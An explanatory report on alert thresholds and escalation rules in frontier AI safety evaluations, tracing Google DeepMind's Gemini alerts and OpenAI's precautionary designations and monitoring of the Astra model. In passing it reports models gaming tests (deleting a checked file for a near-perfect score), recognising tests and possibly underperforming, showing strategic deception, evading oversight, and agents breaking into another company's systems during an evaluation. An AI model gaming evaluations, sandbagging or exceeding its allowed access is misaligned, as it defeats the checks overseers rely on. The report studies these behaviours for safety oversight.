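# Escalation Rules and Alert Thresholds for Dangerous-Capability Evaluations

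## What is an alert in a dangerous-capability evaluation?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would materially help to cause severe harm. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests on their own systems, usually before release, as do government institutes and outside specialists. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

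An alert is a decision that a test result is serious enough to require action. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, the levels at which the developer judges that a model poses severe risk without additional safeguards. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits until a model has plainly crossed a capability threshold will not have them ready. An alert threshold is a lower, measurable level that addresses this problem. A model that crosses it may reach the capability threshold before the next assessment. An escalation rule specifies who receives which findings and what they must do.

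The idea took shape in 2023 and 2024. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed that developers check weaker models for early warning signs before starting a large training run, using tests of widely varying difficulty to track progress towards a danger threshold. The first company policy appeared in September 2023. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, recommended "if-then commitments". *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, an essay that builds on the paper, describes these as commitments that take effect if and when red-line capabilities appear in a frontier system. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gave the general form: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer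 delays release or further development until they are. Part of the appeal was political, because people who expected the danger soon could expect safeguards soon, while those who thought it remote were agreeing to little more than running tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats such commitments as a key part of developers' safety frameworks.

### One test from beginning to end

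An invented case shows how the parts connect. It extends the running example in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* by Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), a guide by practitioners at the security firm Pattern Labs.

A company deciding whether to release a model begins with a threat model, which describes how an actor could use a capability, through a series of steps, to cause harm. In this example, the actor is a software developer at a water utility who has no security training and uses the AI model to write code that spreads through the utility's network and wrecks its machines. These details narrow what the company needs to test. The developer can already program and already knows the site, so general coding help matters little. The developer lacks the skill to get from one machine to other, more important ones without losing control of the attack, which security specialists call lateral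 movement. Gekker and colleagues set the capability threshold at code that achieves this and does damage, for instance by wiping a server, in 10 percent of attempts.

Nobody can try this on a working water utility, so the company builds a simulated network, installs the security software that utilities use, and gives the model 100 attempts. It also works on elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and computing time that bring out the model's best performance, because a determined attacker would do the same. Elicitation can change the evaluation's result. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which tools and step-by-step reasoning raised scores on one cybersecurity benchmark up to twentyfold.

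The score is the number of attempts that succeed. It is an indicator, a measured quantity used to decide whether there is an alert, because the company chose it for that purpose beforehand. The company also set the alert threshold in advance, at five successes in 100 attempts. The gap between the alert threshold and the 10 percent capability threshold is the safety buffer. If the model succeeds seven times, the result is an alert.

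Experts now read the records of the seven successes, because a model can score well without having the capability being tested. Gekker and colleagues describe a hacking exercise in which a model wrote out a command and its correct output without having opened the file; the puzzle had been in its training data. In another test, the score depended on whether a system's output matched a certain file. The system deleted the file, returned nothing, and got a nearly perfect score. The experts should also read the records of the 93 failures, since a model that fails at the last step is much closer to the threshold than one that never gets started. They also need a baseline performance to compare the result with. If the same insider could do almost as well with a search engine, the model's uplift, its improvement on that baseline, is small.

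If the successes hold up, the escalation rule applies. It might require the head of security to hold the release, the engineers to add monitoring and better protect the model's stored weights (the learned numbers a thief would need), and the evaluators to run harder tests. All this has to happen within the lead time, the interval between the alert and the arrival of the danger. If the safeguards take four months and a model that crosses the 10 percent line arrives in three, the alert came too late, even though it was correct.

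### Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and alert thresholds

The 10 percent line concerns what a model can do, but not how many people would attempt such an attack or how much damage they would cause. A risk threshold takes these into account. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as a limit on estimated risk, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI equivalent might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing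 a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

In principle this is the better kind of limit, and Koessler and colleagues argue for it. It applies to harm itself, whereas capability is only a proxy for harm. It puts cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale, so that a company does not unknowingly tolerate far more risk in one field than in the other. It also commits a company to an acceptable level of risk before the results are in, when the company is less tempted to find them acceptable.

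Koessler and colleagues nevertheless recommend that companies decide mainly by capability thresholds, because nobody can yet estimate the risks well enough. There are few past incidents to learn from. The worst outcomes are rare, and estimates are least reliable for rare events. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. A company also has a reason to produce a low risk estimate if a release depends on it. Model evaluations have their own errors, but Koessler and colleagues judge their results significantly less uncertain. They propose setting the tolerable level of risk first, using a threat model to work out the capability at which risk would exceed that level, and then testing for that capability. The risk threshold is used to justify the capability threshold and to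 check it.

Many capability thresholds cannot be measured directly. Anthropic, for example, long defined one of its thresholds as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, gave the company 25 percent on whether its thresholds were quantitative. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that evaluators use proxy tasks because ethics and cost rule out a full rehearsal of the harm. It adds that evaluators cannot run those tasks all the time, and a model may improve between rounds.

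An alert threshold addresses these difficulties. It is a particular score on a particular test, set below the capability threshold by a margin that developers express in months or in "effective compute", a measure of how far training has advanced a model. Google DeepMind uses such thresholds in its safety framework. The idea also appears under other names. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) places a "Yellow Line" of early-warning indicators before the "Red Lines" of extreme risk, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would halt a project.

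### False alarms, misses and the burden of proof

An alert system can raise a false alarm when there is no danger, or miss a danger that is present. For a given test, moving the alert threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

The error rates in the invented case can be calculated if the 100 attempts are independent and the model's success rate is stable. With the alert threshold at five successes, a model whose true rate is 10 percent, which puts it at the capability threshold, will score four or lower and fail to trigger the alert in about 2 percent of tests. A harmless model with a true rate of 2 percent will trigger it by chance in about 5 percent. If the company raises the alert threshold to eight, false alarms from the harmless model fall to roughly one in a thousand tests, but the test misses the dangerous model 21 percent of the time. At three, the test almost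 never misses the dangerous model, but the harmless one triggers an alert in nearly a third of tests. More attempts would reduce both errors but would not help if the simulated network were a poor copy of a real one.

Where to strike the balance depends on values as much as on statistics. Koessler and colleagues observe that people who worry more about harm will set stricter limits, while those who worry more about lost benefits and the cost of safeguards will set looser ones.

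The same arithmetic shows why it matters how a company frames its question. With the conventional 5 percent allowance for error, a company that asks whether the danger has been shown would need 16 successes in 100 to conclude that the true rate is above 10 percent. A company that asks whether it can rule the danger out would need four or fewer to conclude that the rate is below 10 percent. The model's seven successes meet neither standard. They are too many to rule the danger out because a model with a true rate of 10 percent would score seven or lower about one time in five. The first company therefore carries on as before, while the second adds safeguards, because they place the burden of proof differently.

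Small tests make the gap wider. With 20 attempts instead of 100, even a score of zero would not rule out a true rate of 10 percent by that standard. A small test therefore favours release if evaluators have to show danger, but caution if they have to rule it out. Careless elicitation favours release in the first case and can also do so in the second, because a low score may wrongly appear to prove safety.

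*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) reports a study in which 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on research tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten among the experts and by 0.25 among the students. Neither increase was statistically significant, and neither was the difference in how many people reached 8 out of 10, the score OpenAI had chosen as a threshold for increased concern. OpenAI noted that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects, and concluded that the model "may increase" experts' access to information about creating biological threats. That conclusion was fair, but OpenAI admitted it did not know what size of effect should have counted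 as an alarm.

While models are weak, evaluators can rule out a dangerous capability by using a task that is clearly easier than the real one. If the model fails the easier task, it presumably cannot do the harder one either. The Carnegie Endowment described this as the most common approach in 2024. But a model that passes an easy biology quiz has not shown that it can guide a novice through making a weapon. The company just can no longer use the quiz as evidence that the model cannot. As models improve, more of the easy tests stop being useful, and those that remain are slow and expensive. The Carnegie Endowment also doubted that anyone could ever fully rule out a dangerous capability, because better prompting or later additions to a model may bring out abilities that testing missed. "Ruling out" therefore has to mean showing with enough evidence that the model lacks the capability, and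 someone has to decide how much evidence is enough.

An alert threshold must be low enough to give engineers time to act, but high enough that people believe the alerts. A lower threshold gives engineers more time, but more of its alerts will concern models that turn out to be harmless, and Gekker and colleagues warn that evaluators whose tests are too strict may lose the trust they need when a real risk appears. A higher threshold protects that trust but leaves less time. How much time there is depends on how fast models improve, and the early signs in 2024 were concerning. In a talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind reported that scores on most of the company's tests had risen by 10 or 20 percent in the two or three months between two versions of its Gemini model, and that a few weeks of deliberate elicitation had then added about another 30 percent. She also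 noted that little work existed on estimating how long it will take before a model that fails a test today can pass it. Her team tried to estimate this by measuring how much human help a model needed to finish a task, since a quantity that shrinks gradually can be projected forward, unlike a series of failures.

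## How has Google's alert threshold worked in practice?

Google uses the term "alert threshold" in its safety policy and reports when a model meets one, so outsiders can follow some of its alerts from the test result to the decision. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, first published the policy in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The revisions changed some thresholds, and one alert lapsed after such a change.

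### The procedure in version 3.1

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls a capability threshold a Critical Capability Level. It sets five: one each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and two for AI research. A model reaches the CBRN level if, in a set of reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with what they could do without generative AI.

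Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. For later versions of that model, evaluators start with a smaller check for a "material capability change", usually after a round of post-training, the stage that shapes a trained model's skills and behaviour. They look at the version's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may run shortened dangerous-capability tests. Google repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. This process could miss a dangerous skill that general benchmarks do not reflect, particularly if evaluators skip the shortened tests.

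The full assessment relies on early warning evaluations. Evaluators base these on threat models and give the model the tools and computing time that a real user might add. Google sets the alert threshold "marginally earlier" than the capability threshold. The alert threshold need not be a single number, because it can draw on expert judgement and other information as well as scores.

When a model meets an alert threshold, Google's staff assess how close it is to the capability threshold, with outside experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards, such as tighter security for the model's weights, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring its users. If the staff conclude that the model has reached the capability threshold, they must also write a safety case, which is an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an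 acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept that argument before release. The same body can give a small group of trusted testers access to a model without a full assessment if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

For AI research, Google also considers how much its models are speeding up its own work. Google reasons that an attacker may try harder than its evaluators to get weapons advice out of a model, but that nobody is likely to try much harder than Google to use its models for AI research.

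Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower capability thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to evade basic oversight and to work out and use the details of its own situation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review written for frontierrisk by a member of the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes these levels from alert thresholds. An alert threshold signals that a model is approaching another level, whereas a Tracked Capability Level marks a danger in its own right. Google must assess the risk from any model that reaches a Tracked Capability Level and apply proportionate safeguards, but it need not write a safety case.

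### The clause that lets Google move the line

A response plan may also change the alert threshold if Google judges that the model's risks remain acceptable and that its capabilities are still far from the capability threshold. The framework describes this as "updating" the alert threshold to keep the safety buffer appropriate, but when such a model has just exceeded the alert threshold, the sensible update is to raise it.

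There is a good reason for such a clause. Suppose the company in the water-utility example reads the records of its model's seven successes and finds that all of them exploited a weakness real utilities fixed years ago. The alert threshold of five was then too low for this test, and keeping it would cause more false alarms, so the company raises it to eight. But a later model that scores seven will then not trigger an alert, even if its method would work on a real network.

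The clause fits poorly with Google's own definition, which sets the alert threshold marginally below the dangerous level, so a model that crosses the threshold should be close to that level. The model can be far from it only if the test overstated its abilities or Google set the threshold in the wrong place. Google judges whether the model is far from the dangerous level only after seeing the test result. The framework does not require Google to get outside approval for changing the threshold or to publish the old and new values.

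Google can also make the alert threshold more cautious. Version 2.0, from February 2025, allowed Google DeepMind to adjust the threshold or test more often if models were improving so fast that the safety buffer had become too small. Version 3.1 keeps that provision.

### Two alerts in the Gemini 2.5 family

The table gives Google's findings for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, the two fields in which it has reported alerts.

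| Model | Cyberattacks | CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Alert met, capability threshold not reached | Alert not met |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Alert met, capability threshold not reached | Alert met, capability threshold first undecided and later judged not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Alert met, capability threshold not reached | Alert not met under the revised framework |
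| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Alert met, capability threshold not reached | Alert not met |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Google could not rule out that the model was approaching the capability threshold | Google could not rule out the same for biological information |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to meet the cyber alert threshold, but outsiders had to wait for its safety results. On 9 April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released the model without a model card, which describes a model and its safety tests, although the company had promised governments this kind of transparency. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". When the card appeared, an AI governance expert criticised it as meagre, and Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5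 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May, scheduled the next such report for after the general release of the 2.5 series, too late for an alert made public in it to influence the release.

In response to the alert, Google added safeguards against cyber misuse and began testing more often, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that pursues several lines of reasoning at once, differed so much from the earlier models that Google gave it a separate full assessment, which included two sets of cyber tests. The first measured whether the model could attack on its own, using exercises that Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) grades from undergraduate to professional level. Deep Think solved 73 of the 76 easy exercises and all 13 of medium difficulty, but only 3 of the 13 hard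 ones. The second, the "key skills" benchmark, tested how much a model could help an attacker with reconnaissance, writing tools, using tools and staying hidden. Deep Think solved 4 of its 12 hard challenges. Google judged that the model still met the cyber alert threshold but not the capability threshold.

Deep Think was also the first model to meet the CBRN alert. Google tested it with multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions graded by specialists, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of a model. Google found that Deep Think provided uplift "in some stages of some harm journeys", but could not decide whether the model had reached the capability threshold. It released the model anyway, with safeguards it considered sufficient for the risks it had found. These included blocking dangerous answers, monitoring use and shutting down abusive accounts. The security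 of the model's weights already met the standard the framework required for a model at the capability threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar precautionary decisions.

This response was prudent, but the alert had not worked as designed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the CBRN alert threshold. Deep Think, from the same family, reached it and might already have passed the capability threshold. If it had, the lead time would have been zero. Google could respond in time because it had safeguards ready and because it tested a model that it might have treated as a mere variant.

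### Gemini 3 Pro and the harder cyber test

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered the company's next major model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 out of 12 on the hard cyber challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. In two of the 11, the model had found an unintended shortcut. Specialists who read the records counted both as solved because they concluded that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them properly.

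Part of the jump may reflect better elicitation. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. It also allowed more steps and supplied new tools, including web search. Google acknowledged that scores from different generations were therefore not strictly comparable, and explained that it cared more about measuring the newest model well than about keeping the series consistent. That is the right priority for an alert, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how fast models are approaching dangerous capability.

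When a model solves 11 of 12 challenges, the test has little room left to measure improvement. The 12 challenges covered single difficult steps, such as writing code to exploit a known vulnerability. Google had expected them to become too easy and had worked with an outside firm on a second set, in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. This might involve scouting a network, breaking in through a vulnerability, mapping what lies behind it and breaking in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 new challenges from end to end. Google concluded that the model had met the alert threshold but not the capability threshold.

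The conclusion is reasonable because the capability threshold is meant to capture a large fall in the cost of highly damaging cyberattacks. A model that can perform the separate steps of an attack but cannot connect them still leaves much of the work to a skilled person. To look for such a fall in cost, Google's analysts had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. For each attack, they asked one or two specialists what every phase had cost the attackers, and estimated how much of the phase AI could automate.

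The score of zero out of 13 does not measure how far the model got in each attack. Google called the results preliminary, gave no figures for partial completion and named no score on the new set that would count as reaching the capability threshold. Because Google's threshold concerns uplift, the help a skilled attacker gets from a model that completes three of four stages may matter more than whether the model can finish alone.

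The alert remained in effect after the new test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports that this model also met the cyber alert threshold, so the company tested it further. Its cyber capabilities had increased since Gemini 3 Pro but were still below the capability threshold. Google also tested the model in Deep Think mode, which spends more computing time on each answer, and found that it did considerably worse once the cost of that time was included.

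By then, four models in a row had reached the cyber alert threshold, so outsiders learned very little from another report that a model had done so. They needed to know how far the model had moved from that threshold toward the critical capability level, and Google published no measure of that.

### How the CBRN alert lapsed

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold that Deep Think had reached three months earlier. Google also reported that further analysis had shown that Deep Think was below the capability threshold. It did not describe the analysis or say which version of the capability threshold it had used.

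Google changed the threshold in September 2025. Under version 2.0 of its framework, a model reached the threshold if it significantly assisted a low-resourced actor in a way that substantially increased the actor's "ability to cause a mass casualty event". Version 3.0 replaced the test of increased ability with one of additional expected harm at severe scale, and also included actors with medium resources. A model may increase a person's ability by explaining a difficult laboratory procedure well, yet add little expected harm because the person still lacks the materials, practical skill or intention. Google DeepMind (2025) attributed the revision in part to lessons from applying the earlier versions. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, it described the new framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

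The alert appears to have lapsed because the definition had changed, not because the model was less dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, with a notable gain over Deep Think on the cloning questions. It showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories.

However, Google's experts also compared the model's answers with what an attacker could find on the web, and judged that the main benefit was time saved. Outside testers found that the model could save trained users time but gave less trained users little help, and sometimes made them do worse. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work, some with help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others with only the internet.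 Evidence of this kind is closer to real harm than a quiz score, and a company that obtains it should be willing to revise a threshold. But the trial was unfinished and had tested an older model.

Google kept its CBRN protections in place after the earlier alert, although neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.1 Pro met the alert threshold. Its descriptions of the two models show how much the assessment now depended on expert judgement. Google described the information from Gemini 3 Pro in November as accurate and "occasionally actionable". By February, it considered Gemini 3.1 Pro's information "highly accurate and actionable", but still not novel, complete or detailed enough at the critical stages of an attack.

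The alert threshold for AI research is just as hard to determine from outside Google. The company measures progress there with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which a score of 1 equals a solution written by a human expert. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Both models remained below the alert threshold, so it must be above the human reference score, but Google gave no figure for it. A threshold that high may be justified, because the tasks are short and well defined, unlike a researcher's job. Without the figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether Google set the threshold before it saw the scores.

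### Gemini 4 Argon

According to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google's safety buffer is meant to guarantee that if a model stays below an alert threshold, no model the company develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the capability threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold in February 2026. Eight months later, Google could no longer rule out that its new model was approaching the capability threshold for biological information. Google released several smaller models in between, so this does not show that the guarantee failed, but it does show that a finding below the alert threshold can go out of date within eight months.

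The new model was Gemini 4 Argon. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews developers' safety documents in his newsletter thezvi, quotes the summary of its 217-page safety report. Google reported "a significant step up in capability" and could not rule out the model approaching three levels without safeguards: the capability thresholds for cyberattacks and for biological information, and the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness.

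"Approaching" is an odd word to put after "cannot rule out". In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google said that if it could not rule out that a model had reached a capability threshold, it would label the model accordingly and apply matching safeguards. An alert is meant to signal the less serious case of a model that may be approaching a threshold. The summary leaves it unclear whether Google thought Argon might already have reached the threshold, and Mowshowitz found the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

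Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the model against the CBRN and cyber thresholds using internal and independent tests. It also checked for signs that the model had recognised the CBRN tests and deliberately done badly, and measured how well the safeguards for cyber and for chemical and biological harm withstood jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round them. For AI research, it used evidence from the company's own laboratory and found that some parts of the work were becoming automated with humans still involved, but that research as a whole had not sped up significantly.

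Mowshowitz notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, and that evidence conflicts on how much this affects the results. A model that knows it is being tested may not show what it can do, so a low score is weaker grounds for ruling out a danger. Google's staff had earlier found several records in which Gemini 3 Pro showed that it knew its surroundings were artificial, but none in which it had deliberately underperformed.

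On 30 September, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*, Google first gave Argon to trusted cybersecurity specialists in its Fairwind programme and took part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. Paying developers and subscribers were to get it next, followed by everyone else. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, explained in Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* that the specialists and Google's own teams would get the model without its cyber guardrails so that they could use its full abilities for defence. Protection against misuse by this group therefore depended largely on choosing the right people.

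The finding for Argon is the most recent of these. A copy of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page saved in late November 2026 lists only one newer Gemini card, for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash.

### Prompts for closer study, or lines that moved?

The cyber alert mostly worked as an alert should, and Google does not appear to have tried to explain it away. Google responded with safeguards and more frequent tests, and it kept reporting the alert as met while newer models scored higher. It began work on a harder test before the old one was exhausted. It also counted two doubtful successes as evidence of the model's capability.

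Google's handling of the CBRN alert is harder to defend. Google changed its definition of the danger after a model had triggered the alert, and the next major model did not trigger it. The evidence for the new definition may be sound, and Google gave up no safeguards, so the change did little practical harm. But an alert threshold is also a commitment made in advance, and Google itself revised this one.

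Google also changed its threshold for stealth and situational awareness before any model had crossed it. In November 2025, the threshold was a Critical Capability Level called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. In April 2026, Google made it a Tracked Capability Level with almost the same wording. This reclassified the same abilities from a potential source of severe harm to a source of significant harm, and Google no longer had to write a safety case for a model that had them. However, the new level came with explicit rules for accepting the risk, which the old, exploratory level had lacked. Six months after the change, Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the new level.

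The GovAI reviewer welcomed the Tracked Capability Levels because they require action earlier, but found the framework too dependent on Google's own judgement. The two CBRN levels differ only in whether the harm is significant or severe, and the framework does not define the difference. It provides for outside experts "as needed" but does not specify when. According to frontierrisk, the single paragraph on governance leaves out who takes which decision, who can block a release, and what happens if internal teams disagree. Mowshowitz complains that all the leading developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. In his view this works in a company with a strong safety culture and "utterly fails" in one that is testing for show. He considers the decisions so far reasonable, but adds that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

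Google DeepMind concedes in its framework that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is young, and argues that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk. Outside groups tested Gemini 3 Pro with their own methods, and Google reported unfavorable findings, including a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Its reports have also grown longer, from a few pages on Deep Think to more than 200 on Argon, but the added length does not make clear where the thresholds are. Mowshowitz often could not tell what the scores in the Argon report meant, and thought that Google had compared the new model with whichever older one made it look better.

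Google could have answered much of the suspicion about the CBRN alert by assessing Gemini 3 Pro under both the old and new definitions and publishing both results in its report. If the model had stayed below the old alert threshold too, the change of definition would have made no difference. Otherwise, readers could have judged whether the evidence from the laboratory trial and the outside testers justified the new definition.

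## What do other developers do when they cannot rule a danger out?

When OpenAI and Anthropic cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, they have usually treated it as though it had and applied the safeguards for that level. This precautionary designation means a company doesn't have to determine exactly what the model can do, but it works only if the company has already chosen and built the safeguards. OpenAI had done so for its precautionary designations in 2025 and early 2026, but it was less well prepared in August 2026, when the doubt concerned a higher threshold.

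### OpenAI's procedure

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with two capability thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have the safeguards during development. For example, helping a novice make a known biological weapon counts as High, while enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one counts as Critical.

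Before each release, OpenAI runs automated tests that it calls scalable evaluations. Each has an alert threshold, which OpenAI calls an "indicative threshold". This is a score set in advance to signal that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Evaluators test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses requests, and give it the best tools available. They treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capability because elicitation may improve. OpenAI also applies the procedure to updates that bring unexpectedly large gains, and to powerful agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) even if only its staff will use them.

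OpenAI sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert red-teaming, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. It weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were, so a score above an indicative threshold makes it harder to clear the model but is not decisive. If the model seems likely to cross a capability threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards without waiting for a formal finding.

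Once the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report on the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and may decide without them. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

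AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors developers' safety practices, reviewed OpenAI's revised framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It found the new version clearer than the old one about how tests and safeguards fit together, but called it "underspecified", partly because OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

The Preparedness Framework also has no explicit rule for cases where evaluators can neither confirm nor rule out that a model is dangerous. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI gives this as an example of a safety margin it has used in the past, and does not promise to do the same every time. When it published the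 document in May 2026, OpenAI added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

### OpenAI's first precautionary designations

The first designation was for ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology when it was released in July 2025, although the company wrote in the system card, its report on the model's safety tests, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had expected to reach this threshold. In June, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security, which left enough time for the safeguards to be ready at release.

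OpenAI prepared for the cyber threshold in the same way. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* said the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. Scores on hacking exercises had risen from 27 percent with GPT-5 in August to 76 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. Again, the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

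OpenAI has described the High cyber threshold in two different ways, so it is unclear exactly what the threshold required. The 2025 framework defines High as removing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. In the December announcement, OpenAI described it as the ability to develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to assist meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions. Developing such exploits is close to part of the Critical threshold, while a model could assist with intrusions well before it could automate an attack. An evaluator could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model depending on which description they used.

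The required response is also ambiguous. For a model at High in cybersecurity, OpenAI lists safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour as a condition of large-scale use inside the company. But it says the danger these safeguards address arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a long series of actions without human direction. This could mean that every High model needs the safeguards, or that only highly autonomous ones do. The second reading makes the rule a conditional trigger, so OpenAI would need a test for autonomy before applying it. OpenAI had classed autonomy as an area where its measurements were still immature.

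Precautionary designation can also give models with very different capabilities the same label. One model may be rated High because OpenAI narrowly failed to rule out that level of capability, while another with the same rating is far more capable and close to Critical. The first version of the framework also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because it did not use them in practice. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong, argues that these levels helped people think about how capable different models were.

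### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

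OpenAI immediately restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. It also announced that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

Some of the measures that followed also had another cause. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra took no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cited both this incident and the early findings on Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold.

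The 7 August finding led directly to wider monitoring. OpenAI had already required automated monitoring when its most capable models used tools in training and tests, and it now extended this to all use of Astra with tools. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough systems. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule places the burden of proof on those who want to continue. It also sets a deadline and a default action, both of which the framework's procedure for judging capabilities lacks. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

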